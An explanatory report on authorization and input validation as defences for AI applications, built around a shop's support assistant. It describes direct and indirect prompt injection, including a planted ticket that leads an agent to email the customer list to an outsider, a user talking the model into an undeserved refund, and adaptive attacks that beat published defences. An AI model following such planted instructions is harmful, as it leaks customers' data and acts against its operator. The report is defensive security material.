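# Authorization and input validation as defences against data leaks and prompt manipulation in AI applications

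## What are authorization and input validation, and what are they meant to prevent?

Authorization and input validation are basic computer security controls. Authorization determines whether a person or program may read certain data or perform a certain action. Before a program uses a value, input validation checks that it has an allowed type, format or range, or that it appears on a list of permitted values. Websites relied on both controls long before there were products built on language models. Developers now also apply them to AI applications, which send text to a language model and use its output to answer people or to act.

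AI applications need authorization and input validation because they may show data to people who have no right to see it, and because text may steer them into actions their operators never intended. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, which offers no dependable protection against either danger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, therefore assumes that a model cannot reliably judge what it may do. It treats the model's output as something for an authorization check to examine, never as the authorization itself.

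An online shop's support assistant, for example, has four tools, which are functions the model can call through the shop's software. `find_order` looks up an order, `issue_refund` pays money back, `read_customer_list` returns customers' names and contact details, and `send_email` sends a message. Ana, a customer, may see only her own orders. Ben, who works for the shop, may read every ticket (a written request for help) and the customer list, and may email customers. The shop refunds only orders that the courier lost, up to the price paid.

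### What happens in one request

Suppose Ana writes that her parcel has not arrived. Her message is a small part of what the model receives. The application puts the operator's instructions before it, in a block of text called the system message. It also adds a description of each tool, giving its name, its purpose and the arguments it takes (values such as an order number or an amount). According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions also go into the system message. The application may then search the shop's files and add what it finds, such as the delivery policy and an old ticket about the same courier.

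From all this the model produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request made up of a function name and arguments, here `find_order` and Ana's order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model runs nothing itself; other code carries out the request. For tools like the four above, that code belongs to the shop, though Anthropic runs a few others, such as web search, on its own servers. The application appends the result, here the order record, to the conversation and sends it all back to the model, which either writes the reply to Ana or proposes another call. An agent is software that repeats this loop, with the model choosing each action after it has read the result of the last.

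One message from Ana can therefore lead to several tool calls. Ordinary code receives each proposed call before it is executed, and most of the defences discussed in the literature on agents act at that point.

### One stream of text

Ana sees separate messages by separate authors on her screen, but the model receives them as a single prompt. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, a lesson from a course on agents, uses a chat about a customer's order to show how software joins the messages into this prompt, which the model reads from the beginning at every turn. Special tokens mark where the system message ends and where the user's turn starts. These markers are part of the same text, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* describes a chat as "still just a sequence of tokens". Models learn in training to take account of the markers, but no mechanism forces them to.

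A sentence that a stranger typed into a ticket reaches the model in the same stream as the shop's own instructions. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. A prompt injection is text that exploits this by making a model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It is direct if the user writes it, and indirect if it is in content the model reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a ticket. Such content is untrusted, meaning that someone other than the operator or the current user may have written it.

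The direct form came first. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection", and that month a Twitter user asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to "prompt-injection". The programmer Simon Willison popularized the term that September. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect form and demonstrated it against working applications. They showed that even a person with no access to an assistant could attack it by writing something it would later read.

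*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore et al., 2026) groups prompt injection with other failures in which commands and data share one channel. The best known is SQL injection, where text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Parameterized queries solved this by fixing the command's structure before inserting the user's text, so that the database cannot interpret that text as a command. This works because SQL's grammar separates code from values. Ordinary language has no such grammar, so Narisetty and colleagues conclude that software outside the model has to separate commands from data.

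### The checks around the model

Every such check begins with authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Logging in links Ana's session to her customer account, but it does not determine what she may do. Authorization determines that. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, defines authorization in its *Enforce Access Controls Checklist* as granting or denying specific requests from a user, program or process.

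Programmers write authorization rules in three common styles. By role: Ben is a support employee, and support employees may read the customer list. By attribute: the rule compares properties of the person, the data and the circumstances, for instance that a refund may go out only if the order's status is "lost". By relationship: Ana may read an order because she placed it. The last of these fits in one line,

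allow(*u*, read, *o*) if and only if customer(*o*) = *u*,

where *u* is the logged-in user and *o* the order. The value of *u* must come from the login. If the model supplied it, anyone who could steer the model could choose whose orders to read.

Authorizing a tool call requires more facts than that line contains. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by the chain of people and programs whose authority it uses, the operation, its target and arguments, the scope the user delegated, the time and session, and evidence of where the content behind the call came from. A conventional website can usually decide whether to allow a request from the user and the object, since the user clicked on the thing the server then fetches. In an agent, several steps of planning and reading may separate Ana's sentence from the function that runs.

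Input validation is a narrower check of whether data has the properties the code expects. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists a value's size, price, rate, type and well-formedness (compliance with the expected syntax) among the properties that code may need to validate. According to MDN's *Input validation*, the traditional purpose is to stop malicious input that a site would otherwise execute as code or as a command. In the shop, validation can check Ana's incoming message, including its length and the type of any attached file, and the arguments of each outgoing tool call. For example, an amount must be a positive number, and an order number must have the right number of digits.

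The two controls catch different mistakes. If the model calls `find_order` with a correctly formatted number that belongs to Ana's neighbour, the call passes validation, but authorization blocks it because the order isn't Ana's. If the model proposes a refund of minus forty euros on an order of Ana's that the courier lost, authorization allows it because Ana is entitled to the refund, and validation stops the call because the amount is negative. Some rules are harder to classify. A rule that a refund may not exceed the price paid limits a value, like validation, but code can apply it only by looking up a particular order, so a programmer could reasonably call it either one.

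Both controls need an enforcement point, a place where the software checks every request before it takes effect. The idea comes from what the computer scientist James Anderson called a reference monitor in the 1970s. Narisetty and colleagues repeat his three requirements: the monitor examines every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. For the support assistant, one enforcement point belongs between the model's tool call and the code that runs it, and another between the search function and the files it searches. A line in the system message telling the model never to reveal other people's orders is not an enforcement point, because it only adds another sentence to the text the model reads.

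OWASP also recommends that software deny any request that no rule specifically allows, and that it follow least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its current task needs. The assistant doesn't need `read_customer_list` when it is talking to Ana, so her session should not include that tool.

Without such limits the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate rights for someone who lacks them. The shop's software probably connects to its database through an account that can read every order. Ana cannot open her neighbour's order herself, but she can ask the assistant, which can. Programmers can fix the classical version of this flaw by checking the original requester's rights at each step. David C argues that a language model is different because it is "inherently confusable", so developers can only lower the risk and limit the damage,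 and a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. This argument does not settle how much the code around the model can guarantee, which depends on the type of failure.

### Four failures of one assistant

The failures differ in who the attacker is, if there is one, and in whether they cross a defined boundary. A boundary is defined if someone can state it before the request arrives and code can then check whether it is crossed, using facts the application holds. The rule that customers can read only their own orders is a defined boundary, but a rule that the assistant must give sound advice is not, because no code can decide whether advice is sound.

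Data can reach the wrong person without an attack. Ana asks about her late parcel, the application retrieves a neighbour's old ticket about the same courier, and the reply mentions the neighbour and her address. Ana may not even notice. The fault lies with whoever let the search function read every ticket on behalf of every customer. The application could have had a clear rule for which tickets each customer may see, but no code checked this when the search read the tickets.

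In another case the user is the attacker. Ana's parcel arrived, but she wants her money back anyway, so she writes a message that gets the model to call `issue_refund`. This is direct prompt injection, and the shop is the victim. Narisetty and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, which suits their aim of protecting users from third parties, but a shop that opens its assistant to the public cannot make that assumption. The shop has a clear rule to enforce, because it refunds only lost orders, but its code must read the order's status from the courier's record. If the code takes the status from the conversation, Ana can get a refund by claiming that her parcel was lost.

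An outsider can also use the assistant against its user. Someone opens a ticket and puts instructions for the model into it. When Ben asks for a summary of the day's tickets, the model reads the planted text, calls `read_customer_list`, and then calls `send_email` to send the list to the outsider's address. The attacker never interacts with the assistant directly. The victims are the customers and Ben, whose rights the attacker used. Surapani and colleagues count this combination, a permitted read followed by a tool that transmits, among the main threats to agents. It is hard to stop with authorization because Ben may read the list and email customers, and the person who opened the ticket may well be a customer. Each call is within Ben's rights, but together they do something he didn't intend and that no written rule forbids. The shop could add a rule, for example that the contents of the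 list never leave by email, but this would also block some legitimate uses.

Finally, the model's text can mislead a user even when the model takes no action. Suppose a ticket leads the assistant to tell Ben, falsely, that the courier has confirmed a loss, and Ben believes it and approves the refund himself. The attacker is again the author of the ticket, although a model can also produce a false statement with no attacker involved. Narisetty and colleagues call harmful text a content failure and a harmful act by an agent an authorization failure, and the defences they study address only authorization failures. An enforcement point would not stop Ben's refund, because the assistant called no forbidden function, Ben was entitled to everything he read, and he was allowed to approve the refund.

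### How common is injected text?

Evidence about planted instructions outside the laboratory has begun to appear. In April 2026, Google published a study based on Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases, had a language model classify the hits and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, notices meant to keep AI agents away, and a small number of attempts to steal data, most of them crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

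In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. The pages belonged to only 285 of some 24.8 million hosts. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites, and visitors' comments accounted for less than 2%. When they included hits from two further search services, about 70% of all injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display, such as headers and comments in the code. In 5,200 further trials, 13 models summarised pages with injected text. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

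Injected text on the open web is thus real but rare, and it is mostly ineffective against a model that only summarises. This offers the shop limited reassurance, because neither study looked at private email or support tickets, the channels through which a stranger would reach Ben, and an attacker who wants one shop's customer list needs only one ticket. The counts are also minimums, since both teams started from phrases they already knew. Those phrases also matched harmless text, such as tutorials, documentation and news articles about prompt injection. Fewer than half of the 27,860 matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were injections.

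## What can validation check when the input is ordinary language?

Suppose the shop's website has an order-tracking page where customers type their surname, and the program builds its database query by joining strings:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "'"`

For a customer named Smith this works. For a customer named O'Brien it produces

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

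and the page fails. The database's parser, the component that works out a query's structure before the query runs, takes the apostrophe in the name as the end of the string. It finds a customer called O, followed by the word Brien, which fits nowhere. O'Brien meant no harm, but someone who types an apostrophe on purpose can follow it with text that does fit, such as a further condition, and the database will run it. This is SQL injection.

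The parameterized version of the query has a placeholder where the name belongs:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The program sends this text and the surname separately. The database parses the query while the placeholder is still empty, which fixes the query's structure (one table, one condition, one value to compare) before the name arrives. The database then only compares the name with stored surnames, whatever characters it contains. O'Brien finds her order, and the attacker's input matches no customer.

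The fix for SQL injection came from placeholders rather than validation. A validation rule against apostrophes would have rejected the name O'Brien, and the programmer would also have had to anticipate every other character with a special meaning. But a placeholder can stand only for a value, so if customers may choose which column to sort by, the program has to validate their choice against a list of permitted column names.

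### Why a prompt has no placeholder

A language model receives a prompt template and the customer's ticket inserted into it as one sequence of tokens, even though the template looks much like a parameterized query. David C compares SQL injection with two other old weaknesses, cross-site scripting (text on a web page that runs as code in a visitor's browser) and buffer overflows (data that spills into memory controlling the program). In all three, the computer processes instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference, but a language model has no such difference to enforce. In his example, a candidate hides a sentence for the model in the CV she sends to a recruiter's scoring system. The sentence can still change her score, though the developer thinks of the whole CV as data.

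Better labels would not remove the difficulty entirely. If Ana writes "please send the replacement to my office", the shop wants the assistant to act on her words. A database can treat the text in a query's placeholder purely as data, but a message to an assistant is mainly meant to direct what the assistant does. Whether the assistant should follow a request depends on who wrote it and what the task is, which validation can't determine from the form of the sentence.

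The most literal attempt to carry the database solution over to language models was StruQ (short for "structured queries"), published in 2024 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Software puts the instructions and the data in separate parts of the prompt, marks the parts with reserved tokens and deletes any such tokens from the data. The model is then trained to follow only the instruction part. The software is ordinary code and reliably stops an outsider from forging the markers, but the model's obedience to the instruction part is a learned tendency. The papers on StruQ and a successor, SecAlign, originally reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues recount that another team then optimized its attack texts against each defence. These attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against StruQ on one benchmark and about 100% on a second. Against SecAlign,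 the rates were 46% and 88%.

### Three places for a check

Even if the text has no grammar that separates commands from data, validation can still check any structure around it. An AI application can do this in three places.

One such input is the user's message. The shop can limit its length, reject broken character encodings, and accept only photographs as attachments, up to a certain size. These checks stop a customer from pasting in a whole book or uploading a program. They do not evaluate what a well-formed sentence claims, for example that a parcel never came. David C warns developers against the common temptation to add a list of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can rephrase a request in endless ways. The web study by Khodayari and colleagues showed that such lists also match harmless text. A form does more than a phrase list because, if Ana picks her order from a menu, that part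 of her request is no longer free text.

Validation can also check the content that the model reads while it works. Part of this content usually has a structure. In the courier's record, code can check that the status is "in transit", "delivered" or "lost", that the delivery date is a real date and not in the future, and that the tracking number has the right length. A damaged or forged record may fail these tests. They don't apply to free text, which makes up most of a ticket and may also appear in the courier's record as the driver's comments. For web pages, the application can remove content that a browser would not display, which is where Khodayari and colleagues found most injections, but visible instructions would remain.

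The third place to apply validation is the tool call, where the model's output already follows a structure that the developer defines. For example, `issue_refund` might take four arguments.

| Argument | Check | What the check stops | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | Eight digits, and on the list of existing orders | Missing digits, invented orders | The wrong one of two real orders |
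| Amount | A number above zero, at most the price paid | Minus forty euros, four thousand for a forty-euro order | A full refund where the customer asked for half |
| Method | "card" or "voucher" | Any other destination for the money | A voucher for a customer who wanted cash back |
| Reason | Text of at most 300 characters | An empty field, a pasted document | Any sentence of that length, true or false |

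The order number can be validated completely because eight digits allow only a hundred million values, and the code can check whether each one matches an order in the database. A number that passes can only identify an order, so nobody can use it to hide a message to the model. It may still be the wrong order, and authorization has to determine whether Ana may access it.

The reason field cannot be checked this way. Using only lower-case letters and spaces, 300 characters can form about 10^429 different texts, and no rule about length or characters can determine whether a reason is true or whether it contains an instruction. An instruction matters even after the refund, because the shop stores the reason. If Ben later asks the assistant to summarize the month's refunds, the model reads the stored text and may follow an instruction that had no effect on the day of the refund.

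The shop could limit the field to a list of codes such as "lost", "damaged" and "late". The field could then contain only values the developer wrote, so it couldn't carry an outsider's sentence. However, a complaint about a parcel that arrived late and soaking wet would have to go under one code, and the model could still pick a false one. If it picks "lost", software can check that against the courier's record.

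### Validators and detectors

All the checks so far are validators, which test form. Someone writes the rule in advance, the code gives the same answer each time, and if a bad value passes, the rule was wrong or incomplete. A detector instead estimates intent. It is usually a second, smaller model trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. It scores each new text, and the application blocks the text if the score exceeds a threshold.

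Vendors sell both under names like "guardrail" or "input filter", which obscures an important difference between them. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security for applications with language models, proposes a framework that includes "semantic input validation". Any check on what a text means requires judgement, so it would count as a detector in this report. The survey also lists adversarial instructions in natural language among the unsolved problems.

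Changing a detector's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, ten of which contain planted instructions, and its detector catches nine attacks in ten while wrongly flagging 1% of honest tickets. It will flag nine attacks and about a hundred honest tickets, and miss one attack. Raising the threshold would flag fewer honest tickets but miss more attacks. Narisetty and colleagues, citing OWASP's guidance, note that a detector that is itself a language model is also vulnerable to prompt injection from the text it examines.

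### What happened when attackers adapted

The best evidence on how far to trust detectors and similar defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Those evaluations mostly used fixed collections of attacks that predated the defence, or weak automated attacks not tailored to it. Nasr and colleagues instead assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

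In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and revised the most promising ones. Some versions used another language model to suggest revisions, some trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one used the target model's gradients. The researchers also ran a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, which drew more than 500 participants. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, then try again. Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, calendars and chat while some of the content it reads contains planted instructions.

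Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, address jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. Attacks on each succeeded at least 96% of the time. The other ten defences address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text is trusted | Above 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
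| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

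Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's own fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. Many of the attacks that beat these defences presented the harmful action as a routine part of the user's task, and few looked like attempts to override anything. The detectors missed them for the same reason. A detector strict enough to flag such text would also flag much ordinary office correspondence.

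The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, since each faced a different test, or to predict what would happen to the shop next week. For the detectors, the automated attacker received the confidence score after every try. A stranger who opens a ticket gets no such feedback and may not know which detector the shop uses. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken and did not study how hard it was. Even so, the results show that a near-zero success rate against a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps trying. In a subset where automated and human attacks could be compared, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

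Some of the defences made individual attempts less likely to succeed. Depending on the model, 0% to 2.4% of submissions succeeded in the contest task protected by MELON, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% in the same task without it. Participants still found 69 texts that worked.

### Why a low failure rate is not a boundary

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

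1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts. For the shop, that means a hundred tickets, which take almost no effort to send.

In tests of real models, the success rate of attacks also rises with repeated attempts, though less steeply than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a model that Anthropic released in 2025, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases at the first attempt, in 33.6% within ten attempts and in 63.0% within a hundred. The formula would predict 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. Its predictions are too high because attempts are not independent. The model fails early in some scenarios and resists nearly every attempt in others. Opus 4.5 still did better than its competitors, for which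 the rates reached 92%.

Newer models resist prompt injection much better. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes results that Anthropic published for Opus 5 in July. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases at the first attempt and in 2.0% within fifteen attempts. On the same test, the fifteen-attempt rate was 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included.

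The fall from 63.0% to 2.0% exaggerates the progress, however, because the two results come from different benchmarks and different numbers of attempts. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, Anthropic and its partners replaced the older benchmark after Claude models had nearly reached its limit. The new one has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they work in many settings. A good score on it does not measure what an attacker could achieve by adapting to one shop's assistant.

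Resistance also depends on what the model is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. Opus 5 later had no failures in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That is a considerable improvement, though a true failure rate of 1% would also often produce no failures in 129 scenarios. A shop may well choose a small, cheap model for customer support, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, though better than earlier Haiku models, resisted injection less well than Anthropic's larger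 models on a Gray Swan benchmark.

Repeating an attempt does not make a validator more likely to accept it. If the code accepts only eight-digit order numbers, it rejects a nine-digit number every time, however persuasive the ticket that led the model to propose it. An attacker would need to find a mistake in the rule or a way around it.

### What detectors are good for

Detectors still belong in the shop's software because most injected text on the open web is crude, and a detector can block much of it with little overhead and no change to the model. Meta's detectors reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%, according to VentureBeat's comparison of large developers' disclosures. AgentDojo's attacks were fixed, so this result is compatible with an adaptive attack beating PromptGuard, one of Meta's detectors, more than 90% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors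 a "useful—but limited" component, valuable against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

A detector can also be useful without blocking anything. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their texts, and that failed tool calls may reveal them early. If the shop logs every flagged ticket and every call that validation rejects, it may notice an attacker after a few attempts and close the account before many more follow. This works less well against someone who practises elsewhere on the same commercial model, because the shop then sees only the finished text.

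## How does authorization keep an AI application from showing data to the wrong person?

Authorization can keep a neighbour's ticket out of the assistant's reply to Ana, as long as the software checks what Ana is allowed to see before it assembles the prompt. Validation would let the ticket through because it is real and well formed.

Text like this usually reaches the model through a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020, an application searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. Software cuts each document into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. An index stores the vectors. When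 Ana asks a question, the software converts it into a vector and fetches the chunks whose vectors are closest. A second model may then re-rank them.

None of these steps involves permission. A neighbour's complaint about the same courier resembles Ana's own, so the better the search, the more likely it is to find it. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, a study from the software company Red Hat, add the missing condition. For a query *q* from user *u*, a secure search returns only the documents

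{ *d* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit },

where θ is the lowest acceptable relevance and *P* is the authorization rule. An ordinary search applies only the condition before the "and".

### How permissions get lost

To build a search index, a program has to copy the tickets out of the shop's ticket system. It usually logs in with an account that can read all of them, since it would otherwise miss some. If it copies the text without the list of people who may read it, anyone who searches the index can see that text, including Ana, even though the ticket system still correctly denies her access.

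Copied permissions can also go out of date. If Ben moves from support to the warehouse, the ticket system may withdraw his access at once, while the index keeps his old rights until its next update. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports a small benchmark in which the gap between updating a document's record and updating its vector averaged 3.5 milliseconds. A shop that rebuilds its index every night would have a gap of up to a day.

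Sometimes the original access rights were too broad. Suppose someone mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago, and nobody noticed because nobody knew which folder it was in. Ben now asks the assistant what support staff earn, and the search finds the spreadsheet. Every permission check applied the rules correctly, so the shop has to correct the rules. Such mistakes matter more with an assistant because people can find a file without knowing where it is.

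An application can also leak data through its cache. To save money, it may store its answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. If Ben asks which parcels the courier lost this week and Ana asks the same thing an hour later, she may receive the answer written for Ben. The shop can prevent this by storing each answer with the identity or rights of the person it was for, and reusing it only when they match those of the person asking. Servers that run models can leak data in a similar way, because they often share intermediate results between requests that begin with the same text. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to tools, describes experiments that recovered large parts of other users' queries through this sharing. Some frameworks therefore label caches by tenant, meaning a customer or department that shares the system with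 others.

Similar failures have occurred in products. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper by researchers at Microsoft, cite a November 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had found it could let them read personnel documents and chief executives' emails. Budigi and Sirigiri describe an engineer who spent three days debugging a search system that had, in one case, returned another tenant's documents. They blame the data layer rather than the model, and count mistakes in an application's filtering code among the most severe and hardest to detect in production.

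### Why an instruction to the model is not enough

A line in the system message telling the assistant to discuss only Ana's orders does not enforce authorization, because the model would still receive the neighbour's ticket. The model might not be able to tell whose ticket it was, since a chunk from the middle of a complaint may not contain a name.

Checking the finished reply comes too late for a different reason. Sibo Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, points out that a model can give an acceptable answer even when its prompt contains a forbidden fact, so a good answer does not show that the search worked properly. The fact may then appear in a later reply, perhaps paraphrased. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything it receives, so they check authorization before data enters the prompt.

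*Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate that decides whether to release data based on the requester's role and relationship to that data. The gate does not use the text of the request, so a persuasive message cannot change the decision.

Arceo and Narsing tested this kind of separation with 90 requests containing prompt injections, such as claims to be someone else or to be debugging the system. Without a permission filter, 62% to 80% of the requests retrieved another tenant's data, depending on where the software ran. With the filter, none did. The injections probably contributed little to the leaks, since plain questions about another tenant's documents had retrieved them 98% to 100% of the time, and the search returned the documents because they matched the question.

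A developer could also ask a second model to decide who may read what. *ARBITER* (2025) tested a language model as a filter based on users' roles and acknowledges that it does not yet perform well enough for deployment. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, reports that the filter was right for 85% of 389 queries. Its F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken detections, was 0.89, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for a simple fixed filter. Letting a model decide each request would make access a matter of probability again, but a model may still help to find documents with suspicious access rights, which a person can then correct.

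### One search, step by step

When Ana asks why her parcel is late, a permission-aware search could proceed as follows.

1. The server takes Ana's customer number from her login session, never from her message or the model's tool call.
2. Ordinary code works out what that identity allows, here Ana's own tickets and orders and the shop's public help pages. If she may not search at all, the request ends before it reaches a model.
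3. The model proposes search words, such as "late parcel courier". Validation limits their length and the number of results, and the code attaches Ana's permissions to the query. The model can choose the words but has no argument through which to change the permissions.
4. The database looks for the best matches among the chunks Ana may read.
5. The code checks each result against the current rights in the ticket system, in case the index is out of date.
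6. The application puts the remaining chunks into the prompt and calls the model.

Some searches follow links, for example from a ticket to an order and from the order to a courier's report. A user who is allowed to read the ticket may not be allowed to read the report. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence called Retrieval Pivot that repeats the authorization check at every link.

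The application should also keep a record of each request. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing AI in companies, calls for recording at least the query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision and its reason, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. If the neighbour's address appears in a reply, the shop can use this record to find out whether the search returned a forbidden ticket or the address was on a page that Ana was allowed to read.

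All of these steps must run on the shop's servers. In one of Arceo and Narsing's configurations, the user's own software ran the agent's loop and called the filtered search, and nothing leaked. But a modified version of that software could skip the filter by calling an unfiltered search, if the server still offered one. When the server runs the loop, the user can choose what to ask but cannot change how the search works.

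### Where to put the filter

The shop could keep a separate index for each customer. The neighbour's tickets would not be in Ana's index, so a forgotten filter could not reveal them, but the code would still have to open the right index. This design suits a few groups whose documents hardly overlap. Ten thousand customers would need ten thousand indexes, and a document that several departments share needs a copy in each of their indexes. When someone deletes the document or changes its permissions, the shop must update every copy.

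Most shops would prefer one index in which each chunk carries a label saying who may read it. The filter can then be part of the query:

`SELECT text FROM tickets WHERE customer = ? ORDER BY distance LIMIT 5`

The application fills the placeholder with the customer number from the login. The database searches only Ana's tickets and returns the five closest to her question. Arceo and Narsing call this predicate pushdown, because the application pushes the permission condition (the predicate) down into the database.

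Alternatively, the database returns the best matches from the whole collection and the application removes those Ana may not read. This is easy to add to an existing search, but it can leave very little. Suppose a user may read 5% of the documents and permission has nothing to do with relevance. Of ten results, the filter leaves on average

10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The chance that it leaves none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The user may be allowed to see hundreds of useful documents and still be told there is nothing on the subject.

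Fetching more candidates helps, but it adds work. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) shows that an application that needs *k* results and fetches α*k* candidates falls short exactly when the hidden share of the candidates exceeds 1 − 1/α. To find ten results for the user with 5% access, the application might fetch 200 candidates, which makes α 20 and the limit 95%. But the average hidden share is also 95%, so if permission is random, almost half of all searches will still return fewer than ten results. In practice, permission is rarely random. A search about a problem that mostly affects other customers returns mostly their tickets, and the share that Ana may read can be far below her average.

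### What the tests found

For their main experiment, Arceo and Narsing created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They sent 300 questions from users in one department about another department's documents. Unfiltered search returned forbidden text for nearly all of the questions, and filtered search returned it for none. In a second test, which used artificial vectors that made the tenants' documents very similar to one another, unfiltered search leaked on 52% of queries. Neither figure estimates how often an ordinary customer would see someone else's data, because the researchers designed the documents and questions so that one tenant's queries would match another's documents.

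The filter also improved the results. In the artificial test, unfiltered search often ranked another tenant's chunk above the one the user needed. With the filter, the right chunk came first every time.

Arceo and Narsing then tested running the filter after the search. This leaked nothing at any collection size, but recall, the share of the relevant chunks that appeared in the top five, fell sharply even though the software fetched five times as many candidates as it needed.

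| Chunks in the collection | Recall, filter after the search | Recall, filter inside the query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |

In the arithmetic above, the fall in recall depends only on the share of the collection that the user may read, not on the collection's size. The recall figures in the middle column all equal 100 divided by the number of chunks, as expected if a tenant's own chunks stay constant in number while the rest of the collection grows. A department that may read a third of a growing archive would lose much less recall. Ana, with three tickets among 50,000, would lose the most.

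If a filter leaks no data but also finds nothing, users will experience the product as broken. Developers may then be tempted to loosen the filter, so the choice of design also affects security. Speed is a weak reason to loosen it, since in Arceo and Narsing's tests the whole permission check added about 19 milliseconds to a request in which the model took several seconds.

Budigi and Sirigiri, who work at Walmart and Amazon Web Services, compared filtering in an application's code with filtering in the database, using 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, filtering in the application leaked data on two (0.2%), and filtering in the database leaked data on none. The 0.2% reflects the programming mistakes they chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of the rate in real applications. The result does show that such mistakes can occur when an application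 merges results from two systems, because its own code has to apply the filter correctly every time.

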